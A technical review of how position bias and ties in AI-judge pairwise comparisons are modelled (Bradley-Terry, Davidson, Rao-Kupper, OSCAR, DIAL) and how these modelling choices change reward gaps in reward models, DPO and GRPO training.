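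Even this small gain may not come from modelling ties itself. In Davidson's model with no order effect, the expected score, with ties counted as half, responds less to quality when the judge ties more often. Near v = 0, the slope of its log-odds is 2/(2 + ν), which is one minus the probability of a tie between equally good responses. A judge that ties on 25% of such pairs therefore looks 25% less sensitive, so separate tie parameters can partly make up for the missing sensitivities. OSCAR, which has sensitivities but no tie term, had a lower log loss than the Davidson version on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues did not test a model with both sensitivities and a tie term.

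OSCAR prevents an order effect from being mistaken for low sensitivity, but the same arithmetic shows that a judge's tendency to declare ties can still be mistaken for it. Tie rates in *DIAL* ranged from 0.2% to 24.7% across judges and datasets, so the distortion could be noticeable for some judges and negligible for others.

The comparison is also of little use for judging how well each model predicts ties, because Liu and colleagues scored only the expected result. A certain tie and an even chance of a win or a loss both have an expected result of one half. Anyone who needs the probability of a tie would have to compare the models on all three outcomes.

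*DIAL* left ties out of its main analysis. Ties made up 6.6% of verdicts on Chatbot Arena, 6.7% on MT-Bench and 11.1% on PandaLM, a benchmark with responses from five early open models. Counting them as half-wins led to the same broad conclusions. *DIAL* had excluded a judge that declared ties on more than half of the comparisons in every dataset, so this result applies only to judges that usually name a winner.

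### When most pairs appear in one order

*DIAL* collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on those three datasets. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so deleting verdicts could show how well each method worked on an unbalanced design. The fitted order effects differed widely in size and direction, and judges with larger effects generally gave more inconsistent verdicts.

For its main test, *DIAL* used the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the response order was swapped, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2. The first design was balanced. The second kept all the verdicts in one order and only 5% of those in the other. To this second design, the third added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, regardless of content.

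Models with an order term predicted held-out human votes about equally well in all three designs. A Bradley-Terry fit that pooled all the judges and ignored order became much worse in the one-sided design. The artificial judges made its predictions worse still, and also worsened those of a version of DIAL without the order term.

In a further test on Chatbot Arena, *DIAL* reduced the share of swapped verdicts to zero, and the models with an order term remained stable. When no pair is shown in both orders, these models have to estimate the order effect from loops of comparisons among three or more systems. Swap-and-average can't be used here because it needs verdicts from both orders.

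*DIAL* did not run swap-and-average on the balanced data either. The nearest substitute is its model without an order term, fitted to verdicts from both orders. *DIAL* then rescales the scores to match human votes, which would undo any attenuation that was the same for every system. The experiments are therefore good evidence for an order term when the design is unbalanced, but they can't show how much swap-and-average distorts the size of the gaps between systems.

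### Using a few human votes

Removing the order effect leaves the AI judges' own preferences, which may differ from people's. *DIAL* corrects for this with a small number of human votes. It first estimates each judge's scores and order effect, then averages the scores into a consensus. In the simplest version, it uses the human votes to estimate only one number and multiplies every consensus score by it. The number is below one if people's preferences are less decisive than the consensus, and above one if they are more decisive.

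Estimating one number takes far fewer votes than estimating a score for each system. With N systems and n human votes, the expected excess log loss from using human votes alone is about (N − 1)/(2n). If the consensus has the right shape, the anchored method's expected excess is about 1/(2n). With 20 systems and 200 votes, the excess is about 0.0475 for human votes alone and 0.0025 for the anchored method.

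If people and AI judges disagree about more than scale, the anchored method has an additional error Δ that more human votes can't remove. Using human votes alone is then better once the number of human votes n exceeds (N − 2)/(2Δ), where N is the number of systems. With 20 systems and Δ = 0.01, the threshold is 900 votes.

An adaptive version lets the human votes change the consensus as well. It sets the weight of the AI verdicts by approximating how well the model would predict a human vote left out of the fit at each weight. On Chatbot Arena, both versions agreed closely with the ranking from held-out votes, even with few human labels. With fewer than 800 votes, the human-only model sometimes had no finite solution. With only 2,000 AI verdicts, the adaptive version kept improving as human votes were added, while the anchored version hardly changed.

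The consensus can also be wrong for a particular group of prompts. *DIAL* tested whether one consensus, multiplied by a constant, could fit human votes on prompts in languages other than English. With all the available training votes, the test rejected this fit in every usable split of the data. When the consensus came only from AI verdicts on those prompts, the test rejected none of the fits. A few human votes can correct the scale of the scores, but they can't make one ranking fit two groups of prompts that need different rankings.

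### Earlier corrections and a use in social science

Order corrections for language models began with a single parameter per judge. Liusie and colleagues tested this correction in 2024 on two small models that judged the quality of stories. Mistral-7B gave the first story an average probability of 0.51 of being better, so the correction had little effect. Llama2-7B gave the first story 0.78, and the correction greatly improved its agreement with human ratings.

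The more biased judge sometimes agreed better with human ratings. When both orders were used, the rank correlation with human coherence ratings was 0.42 for Llama2-7B and 0.39 for Mistral-7B, though Mistral did better on complexity.

Liusie and colleagues also compared corrected single-order verdicts with the same number of verdicts from pairs judged in both orders. The results were similar, though single orders often did better when there were few comparisons, and both orders were sometimes slightly better with more. This supports the argument that a second query can be more useful on a new pair than on the same pair reversed, but the advantage was small.

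Researchers who use AI comparisons for measurement don't always fit an order term. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models compare political texts by how much fear of immigration they expressed, how negative a campaign advertisement was, or how much a member of Congress was grandstanding. They averaged the choice probabilities over different orders, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, and compared the scores with those from human comparisons.

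Asking the model to rate each text from 1 to 9, and averaging over the probabilities of the nine digits, generally ranked the texts as well or better. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B reached these rank correlations with the human scores:

| Quantity measured | Pairwise comparison | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
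| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Averaging probably explains little of this difference, because it shrinks gaps without reversing any preference, and a rank correlation ignores the size of gaps. Averaging could matter more in a study that uses distances between texts, for example to measure how far apart two parties are. Licht and colleagues did not fit an order term, so their results can't show how large that effect would be.

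### Confidence intervals when judges share prompts

If 20 judges compare the same two responses, their errors are likely to be related. For instance, the weaker system may have written an unusually good answer that all 20 judges prefer. Treating their verdicts as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the systems makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

Liu and colleagues handle this by treating the prompt as the unit of evidence. They add up the errors for all verdicts on a prompt and calculate the uncertainty from how these totals vary between prompts. To test the method, they simulated eight systems and five judges, with every judge seeing the same pair on each prompt. In the main setting, the judges had order, length and family biases, and their errors were related. The table shows how often a 95% interval for one system's probability of beating another contained the true value.

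| Simulated verdicts | OSCAR, grouped by prompt | OSCAR, verdicts treated as independent | No bias terms, grouped by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases and related errors | 94.4–95.2% | 82.8–84.1% | 36.3–55.3% |
| Related errors only | 96.3% | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| Biases only | 95.4% | 95.0% | 38.1% |
| Neither | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Coverage of about 83% means the true standard errors were roughly 1.4 times the calculated ones, so the verdicts carried about as much information as half as many independent verdicts would have.

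Leaving out the bias terms did more harm. Coverage fell from 55.3% with 1,000 verdicts to 36.3% with 10,000, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong values. The simplified model omitted all three bias terms, so the missing order term was not the only cause. The simulation also put the wordier system first on 85% of prompts, which made the length term especially important for the win probabilities. The order term mattered most for the judges' sensitivities. With 10,000 verdicts, adding it alone reduced the average error from 0.191 to 0.046, and the full model reduced it to 0.038.

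These conditions favour OSCAR, since the simulated verdicts followed its equation and included no ties. Regardless of the equation, the need to group verdicts by prompt depends on how many each prompt has, which is about 121 in MT-Bench and barely more than one in UltraFeedback.

### When the order effect varies between pairs

OSCAR and DIAL both give each judge a single order effect. *DIAL* simulated violations of this assumption by adding a random amount to a judge's order effect for each pair of systems. When these amounts had a standard deviation of 1, the adaptive method's excess log loss on human votes rose from 0.0013 to 0.0027. This was still less than half the 0.0059 from human votes alone, and the method also did better than the version with no order term.

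This result is reassuring about random variation, which largely cancels out over many pairs. It is less reassuring about variation that is correlated with a feature of the responses, such as their length, because those errors need not cancel.

### Biases that the data cannot separate from quality

Swapping the responses separates the order effect from quality, but it can't separate OSCAR's family term from quality. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each with one system and one judge. Both judges choose each system half the time. The systems may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or the first system may be better by 1, with its own family's judge biased against it by 1 and the other judge biased in favour of its own family by 1. Both cases give the same verdicts, but an unbiased judge would prefer the first system 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in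 the second. Verdicts from a judge in a third family, with no system in the comparison, could distinguish the two cases.

This problem affects the length term less when the model scores systems, because the same system writes answers of different lengths. But a system's longer answers may be better than its shorter ones, and OSCAR would count part of that difference as bias.

Xu and colleagues confirmed on real verdicts that extra comparisons don't help estimate the bias towards elaborate answers when every response has its own score. Changing the assumed size of the bias left the model's fit exactly the same, even with 26 times as many comparisons. When they paired plain and elaborate versions of the same content and gave each pair one quality score, the fit did depend on the assumed size. The difference in log-likelihood between the assumed values rose from 10.8 with eight pieces of content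 to 172.7 with 40.

Statistical software will usually estimate the length bias anyway, because most methods include a penalty or prior that favours small values. In the model that Xu and colleagues examined, using such a penalty or prior amounts to assuming that length and true quality are unrelated. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better. With the length correction, the model identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

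Xu and colleagues also estimated order effects for fifteen judges. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements. Five answers in each set were fully correct, and some were made elaborate without adding content. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows the share of the five correct answers that a plain Bradley-Terry model found, and the share found after correcting for order and elaboration.

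| Judge | Order effect b | First slot chosen between equals | Best answers found, plain model | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.36 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 59% | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 had a much larger order effect than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it found all the best answers without any correction. Its result comes from one set of 30 answers, but GPT-5.1 did the same on three sets. With both orders in the data, an order effect favours no particular answer. Llama's main problem was its preference for elaborate answers, which swapping the order can't remove. Across the five judges with the clearest bias of this kind, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as the plain model.

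Trusted labels can show whether a length correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected model agreed with a small set of these labels at least as well as the uncorrected model did. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, which came from 60 sets of answers. Helpful corrections passed only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

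## Effects on reward models and preference optimisation

A rule for handling order effects and ties can change the trained model even if it leaves every ranking the same, because it can change the size of the reward gaps, and a larger gap moves the model further during training.

### How developers handle close pairs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues averaged their judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses and kept every pair. Other developers avoid close pairs, according to two 2024 technical reports quoted by Chen and colleagues. The Llama 3 team used DPO only on pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

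*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) trains a model to reframe how people explain events in their lives. A language model scores candidate reframings, and the training pipeline pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, breaking ties at random. It keeps the pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.5.

Keeping only strong preferences exaggerates the reward gaps between responses, much as swap-and-discard does. With Agresti's data on two typewriter ribbons, a reward model would learn a gap of 1.22 from the mild preferences and 2.44 from the moderate ones, although both sets compare the same two ribbons.

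A different drawback of pairing the best response with the worst is that the labels don't indicate how large the score gap should be. Each pair gets a single label, always a clear win, and the usual loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the limit has to come from the network or from when training stops.

*Beyond Pairs* (2026) keeps tied responses but doesn't compare them with each other. It ranks several responses to a prompt, places those with the same score in one layer of a graph, and computes the loss only from comparisons between layers. Two tied responses can still end up with similar rewards because they rank above or below the same other responses.

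### From reward gaps to a trained model

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. At the optimum, the odds of producing response i rather than j are

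(reference model's odds) × e^((r_i − r_j)/β)

DPO is designed to reach the same solution. That solution depends on the reward gap and β only through their ratio, so multiplying every gap by 0.66 has the same effect as dividing β by 0.66.

The table uses the earlier example of a judge with v = 1, b = ln 4 and independent verdicts, and sets β to 0.5.

| Method | Learned gap | Change in the odds of i over j | β with the same effect on the true gap |
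|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with an order term | 1.00 | × 7.4 | 0.50 |
| Swap-and-average | 0.66 | × 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Swap-and-discard | 2.00 | × 54.6 | 0.25 |

A developer who tries several values of β and tests the resulting models will unknowingly correct for most of a uniform change, so these differences matter less in practice than their size suggests.

Tuning β can't correct a change in preference gaps that varies between prompts. Suppose a judge with no order effect labels the mathematics prompts, another with b = ln 4 labels the writing prompts, and the developer averages the labels over both orders. A true gap of 1 stays at 1 in mathematics but shrinks to 0.66 in writing. Any single β will then move the model too far on one kind of prompt or not far enough on the other.

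Some training methods remove part of this problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. If all the reward gaps between responses to one prompt shrink by the same factor, the factor cancels, even if it differs between prompts. GRPO does not correct gaps that shrink by different factors within a prompt, which happens when a judge relies more on position for longer responses.

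### Losses that include ties

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both give the probability of a tie, so a developer can use its negative logarithm as the loss for a tied pair. Let d be the score gap r_i − r_j that the network currently gives. In the Rao-Kupper model, the losses are

i wins: −log σ(d − α)

tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(e^(2α) − 1)

In Davidson's model, with Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν, they are

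i wins: −d/2 + log Z

tie: −log ν + log Z

The gradient shows how hard each label pushes the gap d up or down. In the Rao-Kupper model, the upward push is σ(α − d) for a win and σ(α − d) − σ(α + d) for a tie. The push from a tie has the opposite sign to d, so it moves the gap towards zero.

In Davidson's model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference d is s − F(d), where s is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and F(d) is the expected score. This is the κ-Elo update applied to a network instead of a list of ratings.

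A third option is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and count a tie as half a win for each side. The push from a tie is then ½ − σ(d). The table compares the three methods in the setting Chen and colleagues used, where equally good responses tie half the time under both tie models (α = ln 3 and ν = 2).

| Current gap d | Half-wins: win | Tie | Rao-Kupper: win | Tie | Davidson: win | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
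| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

When ν = 2, Davidson's loss is twice the half-win loss for a gap of d/2, apart from a constant. This holds for the same reason that Elo's half-point fits this case. Using Davidson's loss in DPO is then the same as counting ties as half-wins and halving β.

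In DPO, d is β times the change in the log-odds of producing i rather than j, relative to the reference model. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write i as j, training on a tie therefore pushes the model to keep that ratio, not to make the two responses equally likely.

Developers often set the tie parameter by hand. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) uses the Rao-Kupper loss with α = ln 5, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same value to train another video reward model. This value implies that equally good items tie two-thirds of the time, so it would be a poor choice for an AI judge that never declares a tie. If the true gap is 1 and the data contain no ties, fitting with the Rao-Kupper loss at α = ln 5 gives a gap of 2.19, and fitting with Davidson's loss at ν = 2 gives a gap of 2. Estimating the parameter from the judge's tie rate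 avoids this inflation.

### Adding the order effect to the loss

The order effect enters these losses in the same place as in David's model. Let d now be the score of the response shown first minus the score of the one shown second, and replace d with d + b throughout. With Z = e^((d + b)/2) + e^(−(d + b)/2) + ν, the losses are

first wins: −(d + b)/2 + log Z

second wins: (d + b)/2 + log Z

tie: −log ν + log Z

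If the judge never declares a tie, ν = 0 and these reduce to the single-order loss given earlier. For DPO, d is the difference in implicit reward, and b is still on the judge's log-odds scale.

Suppose the order term b is ln 4 and the network currently gives two responses equal scores. The model then gives the response in the first slot a 0.8 probability of winning, so a win for the response in the second slot is stronger evidence. A first-slot win produces a gradient of size 0.2 on the score gap, and a second-slot win produces one of size 0.8, each in the winner's favour. Without the order term, both would be 0.5.

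If a judge favours the first slot but declares a tie, the second response is probably better. With an order term in the loss, the gradient from a tie is therefore zero when d = −b. A loss with a tie term but no order term puts that zero at d = 0, which treats the two responses as equal. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this error on average, but if pairs are shown in only one order, the error remains in every tie.

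A developer can estimate the first-slot bias b while training the network, increasing it whenever the first slot wins more often than the model predicts. But in DPO every reward gap starts at zero, so the first estimates of b will be too small. The estimate may become unreliable again if the network later memorises the labels and makes the gaps too large. It is probably safer to estimate b beforehand from swapped pairs and then hold it constant during training. The developer uses b only to interpret the labels and leaves it out of the final reward.

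### What forced choices do to the reward

Many preference datasets come from annotators who had to name a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a reward model learns if some of those choices were really ties. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model, but pick at random when they would have preferred to call a tie. Writing θ for e^α, they prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data learns the gap

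g(v) = v + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−v)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−v)) ]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to v, so the learned gap is smaller than the true gap. For example, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 when θ = 3. The difference can't exceed log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 when θ = 3.

Forcing a choice by splitting ties at random attenuates the learned gap in the same way as swap-and-average, with the threshold α in place of the order effect b. The probability that i is preferred becomes ½[σ(v + α) + σ(v − α)], which is the formula for averaging two orders. The reward model therefore learns the same gap from forced choices with α = ln 3 as from averaged labels with b = ln 3.

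The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that annotators choose at random between responses they would call tied. If they instead pick whichever response seems slightly better, as the 2-AC model suggests tasters do, the probability of choosing i is σ(v) and there is no bias. With v = 1 and θ = 3, annotators would call a tie on 42% of pairs. They would pick i on 62% of those pairs if they chose by the small difference they perceived, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

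Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a corrected loss for data with forced choices. Their theorem implies that the loss should be −log σ(g(d)), so that training settles at d = v. Their printed algorithm instead uses −log σ(g⁻¹(d)), where g⁻¹(d) is the larger gap that g would shrink to d. Training then settles at d = g(g(v)), which applies the attenuation twice. When θ = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.33.

They tested this algorithm with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out preferences was 53.3% with ordinary DPO, 55.8% with θ = 2, 60.4% with θ = 5 and 59.6% with θ = 10. All four figures are multiples of 1/240. If the test set had only 240 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

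A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with θ = 5, produced responses that beat those from ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decisive comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2. If the code followed the printed algorithm, these improvements can't have come from restoring the true gaps. Smaller gaps keep the model closer to the reference model, which may have helped.

### Training on ties that AI judges declared

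Only one of the training experiments with ties described here used ties that AI judges declared. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. Llama labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labelled 3,553. These ties came from the direct question, not from verdicts that conflicted when the order of the responses was swapped.

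So few ties would have had little effect on training, so Liu, Ge and Zhu built datasets with different proportions of tied pairs. They trained one model with ordinary DPO, which used the original human choices for the tied pairs, and another with the Rao-Kupper loss and θ = 5. One AI model labelled the ties and a different one judged the results.

The Rao-Kupper model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when the data contained only ties. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged, the win rate was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The results were slightly worse with the roles reversed, possibly because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

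A model trained with DPO only on ties should not change. It starts equal to the reference, so every reward gap is zero, and at that point the gradient from a tie is also zero. The model's high win rate suggests that training the other model on the original choices for those pairs made it worse. This is a good reason not to treat such pairs as clear wins, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the tie loss.

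The mixed datasets are more informative, because the wins change the model and the ties can then limit that change. A third condition that dropped the tied pairs would still have been useful. Liu, Ge and Zhu also don't mention swapping the order of the responses when the AI judges compared the trained models.

### Constructed ties in translation and summaries

Chen and colleagues constructed ties from pairs of similar quality. For translation from Chinese and French into English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie, so half of the pairs were ties.

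For summaries, a model was first trained on human preferences with DPO. The pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt was then treated as a tie, which produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

"On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties" compares four ways of training: ordinary DPO on clear pairs, ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs, and the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO on the same combined data. When ordinary DPO is trained on tied pairs, each tie counts as a win for the slightly better response.

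Adding ties to the training data for ordinary DPO made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. This supports the common practice of dropping ties, if the alternative is to record a near-tie as a win. With ties included, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

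The reward gaps on unseen Chinese-English pairs show what each method learned. These figures are for β = 0.1.

| Training method | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson version | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

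Dropping ties made the model overconfident about tied pairs, a fault that performance scores alone don't show. The model trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average gap close to zero, but the individual gaps were huge. For most of these pairs, it assigned a probability close to 1 to one translation being better, although BLEURT scored the two about the same. A reward model with this fault could train a language model to favour some responses for no good reason.

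Chen and colleagues also used the reward gaps to classify unseen pairs as wins or ties. With the Rao-Kupper rule and β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of clear pairs and 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of ordinary DPO with their Davidson version shows the benefit of recording a near-tie as a half-win instead of a full win. It doesn't show that an explicit tie model is better than half-wins, because at the value of ν they chose, the Davidson version is equivalent to half-win DPO with half the β and twice the loss. Doubling the loss should hardly matter, because their optimiser rescales the gradients.

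Chen and colleagues also used BLEURT both to select the ties and to measure translation quality, which favours methods that reproduce its scores. They ran each experiment with a single random seed and didn't tune the tie parameters. An AI judge's ties may be less reliable than those selected with BLEURT, since some will result from the display order or from the judge missing real differences.

### Ties in video reward models

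In a later, larger test, Jie Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 comparisons of AI-generated videos. Annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and how well each video matched its prompt, and could declare a tie on each. The table compares two reward models with the same architecture, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other with the Rao-Kupper loss.

| Quality judged | Random scores, ties included | Bradley-Terry, ties included | Rao-Kupper, ties included | Bradley-Terry, decisive pairs | Rao-Kupper, decisive pairs |
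|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4% | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match to prompt | 37.3% | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall | 41.9% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

For the columns that include ties, the evaluation counted a pair as a tie whenever the reward gap fell below a threshold, using the threshold that gave each model its highest accuracy. Random scores can do well under this method if the threshold is high enough to make almost every pair a tie. On motion quality, the Bradley-Terry model picked the winner on 73.5% of decisive pairs but did hardly better than random scores when ties were included, because its reward gaps didn't show which pairs people found equal.

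The Rao-Kupper loss made the reward model substantially better at recognising ties in visual and motion quality, but no better at choosing winners, and overall accuracy barely changed. Jie Liu and colleagues didn't train a video generator with each version of the reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether better recognition of ties leads to better videos.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley-Terry, half-win and Rao-Kupper reward models, using ties constructed from pass/fail labels. People marked each of 250,000 videos as a pass or a fail. A passing video beat a failing one, and two videos with the same label tied. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on wins alone. The half-win model was trained on 350,000 wins and 150,000 ties between passing videos, and the Rao-Kupper model on the same data plus 150,000 ties between failing videos.

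Lian and colleagues then used each reward model to train HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with a form of GRPO. An automatic test measured how realistic people looked in the videos, and a separate reward model scored motion quality.

| Reward model | Reward model accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Bradley-Terry, no ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
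| Rao-Kupper, ties among passes and fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Half-wins, ties among passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The half-win model produced the best generator, although it was less than one percentage point more accurate than the other models. With another method of reading a score from the network, half-wins again improved the result for the realism of people, from 0.867 to 0.886.

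The Rao-Kupper result is harder to interpret because Lian and colleagues changed the data and the loss together. They explain the result by arguing that failing videos aren't really tied, since one may be slightly distorted and another completely broken. This is plausible and may apply to AI labels too. When a judge calls a tie because both responses are wrong, one may still be much more wrong than the other. But the experiment can't show how the Rao-Kupper loss would have performed with ties only between passing videos.

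Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two items that both pass are equal in quality or differ only negligibly. If one could still be clearly better, the shared pass shouldn't count as a tie.

They attribute the generator's improvement to smaller score differences among good videos. Without ties, the loss doesn't limit those differences, so a video with some irrelevant feature can get an unusually high reward, which training then exploits. The benefit can't come only from a smaller reward scale, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four failing videos score 0, three passing ones score 3 and another passing one scores 5. The last gets a normalised reward of 1.75. If training on ties lowers its score to 3.5, its normalised reward falls to 1.23. Ties help by bringing the good videos' scores closer together relative to the gap between good and bad videos.

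Another experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to its usefulness. Lian and colleagues added a second loss that trained the half-win model to classify single videos as passes or fails. The model's accuracy barely changed (78.3%, against 78.5% without the extra loss), but the generator's realism score fell from 0.900 to 0.883 and its motion score from 0.330 to 0.115. Comparing cleaning rules only by the reward model's accuracy could therefore miss their most important effects.

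### Using the strength of a preference

Another approach is to record how strong each preference is, so that a close pair has less influence than a lopsided one. A margin loss replaces the usual loss with −log σ(d − m), where m is larger for stronger preferences, so the network must make the gap d larger before the loss becomes small. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed margin gives the Rao-Kupper loss for wins, with m in place of α.

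A scaled loss instead multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is like repeating a strong preference several times in the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains its standard reward models on human preferences with this loss, citing earlier evidence that it works better than a margin.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared these methods on labels from AI judges. They used UltraFeedback, in which language models had scored each response, and measured the strength of each preference by the difference between the two scores. They also proposed a method that needs no scores. An annotator says which of two preferences is stronger, and the model's current reward gap for the weaker one becomes the margin for the stronger one.

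The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over six training runs. A larger reward model judged which responses were better. AlpacaEval 2 is a separate benchmark that corrects for response length.

| Loss | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
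| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Compared preferences, each one equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

Information about preference strength improved the generated responses even when it hardly changed accuracy. The margin based on score differences led to better responses than the scaled loss, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* favoured scaling. The two settings differ in several ways, including whether the labels came from humans or AI and whether training used a separate reward model or DPO, so the better choice may depend on the setting.

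The last two rows used the same loss but different samples of comparisons. Choosing pairs at random made strong preferences more common in the position that the loss trains on. Representing each preference equally in that position raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points but produced worse responses. Accuracy rose on weak preferences but fell on strong ones. The overall gain remained when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the comparisons with uninformative labels, so it seems to have come from the sampling.

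Chittepu and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-4.1 to compare 5,000 preferences from the original data. They discarded the 7.9% of comparisons that were ties. The new method won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while margins based on scores won 56.9%. Accuracy was about 63%, almost the same as for ordinary DPO.

These methods don't remove an order effect from the original labels. If an AI judge grades two responses in one prompt, its position bias becomes part of the margin or the weight. The margin will be too large when the better response is in the favoured position and too small when it's in the other. Comparing two preferences adds another order to control, since one has to come first.
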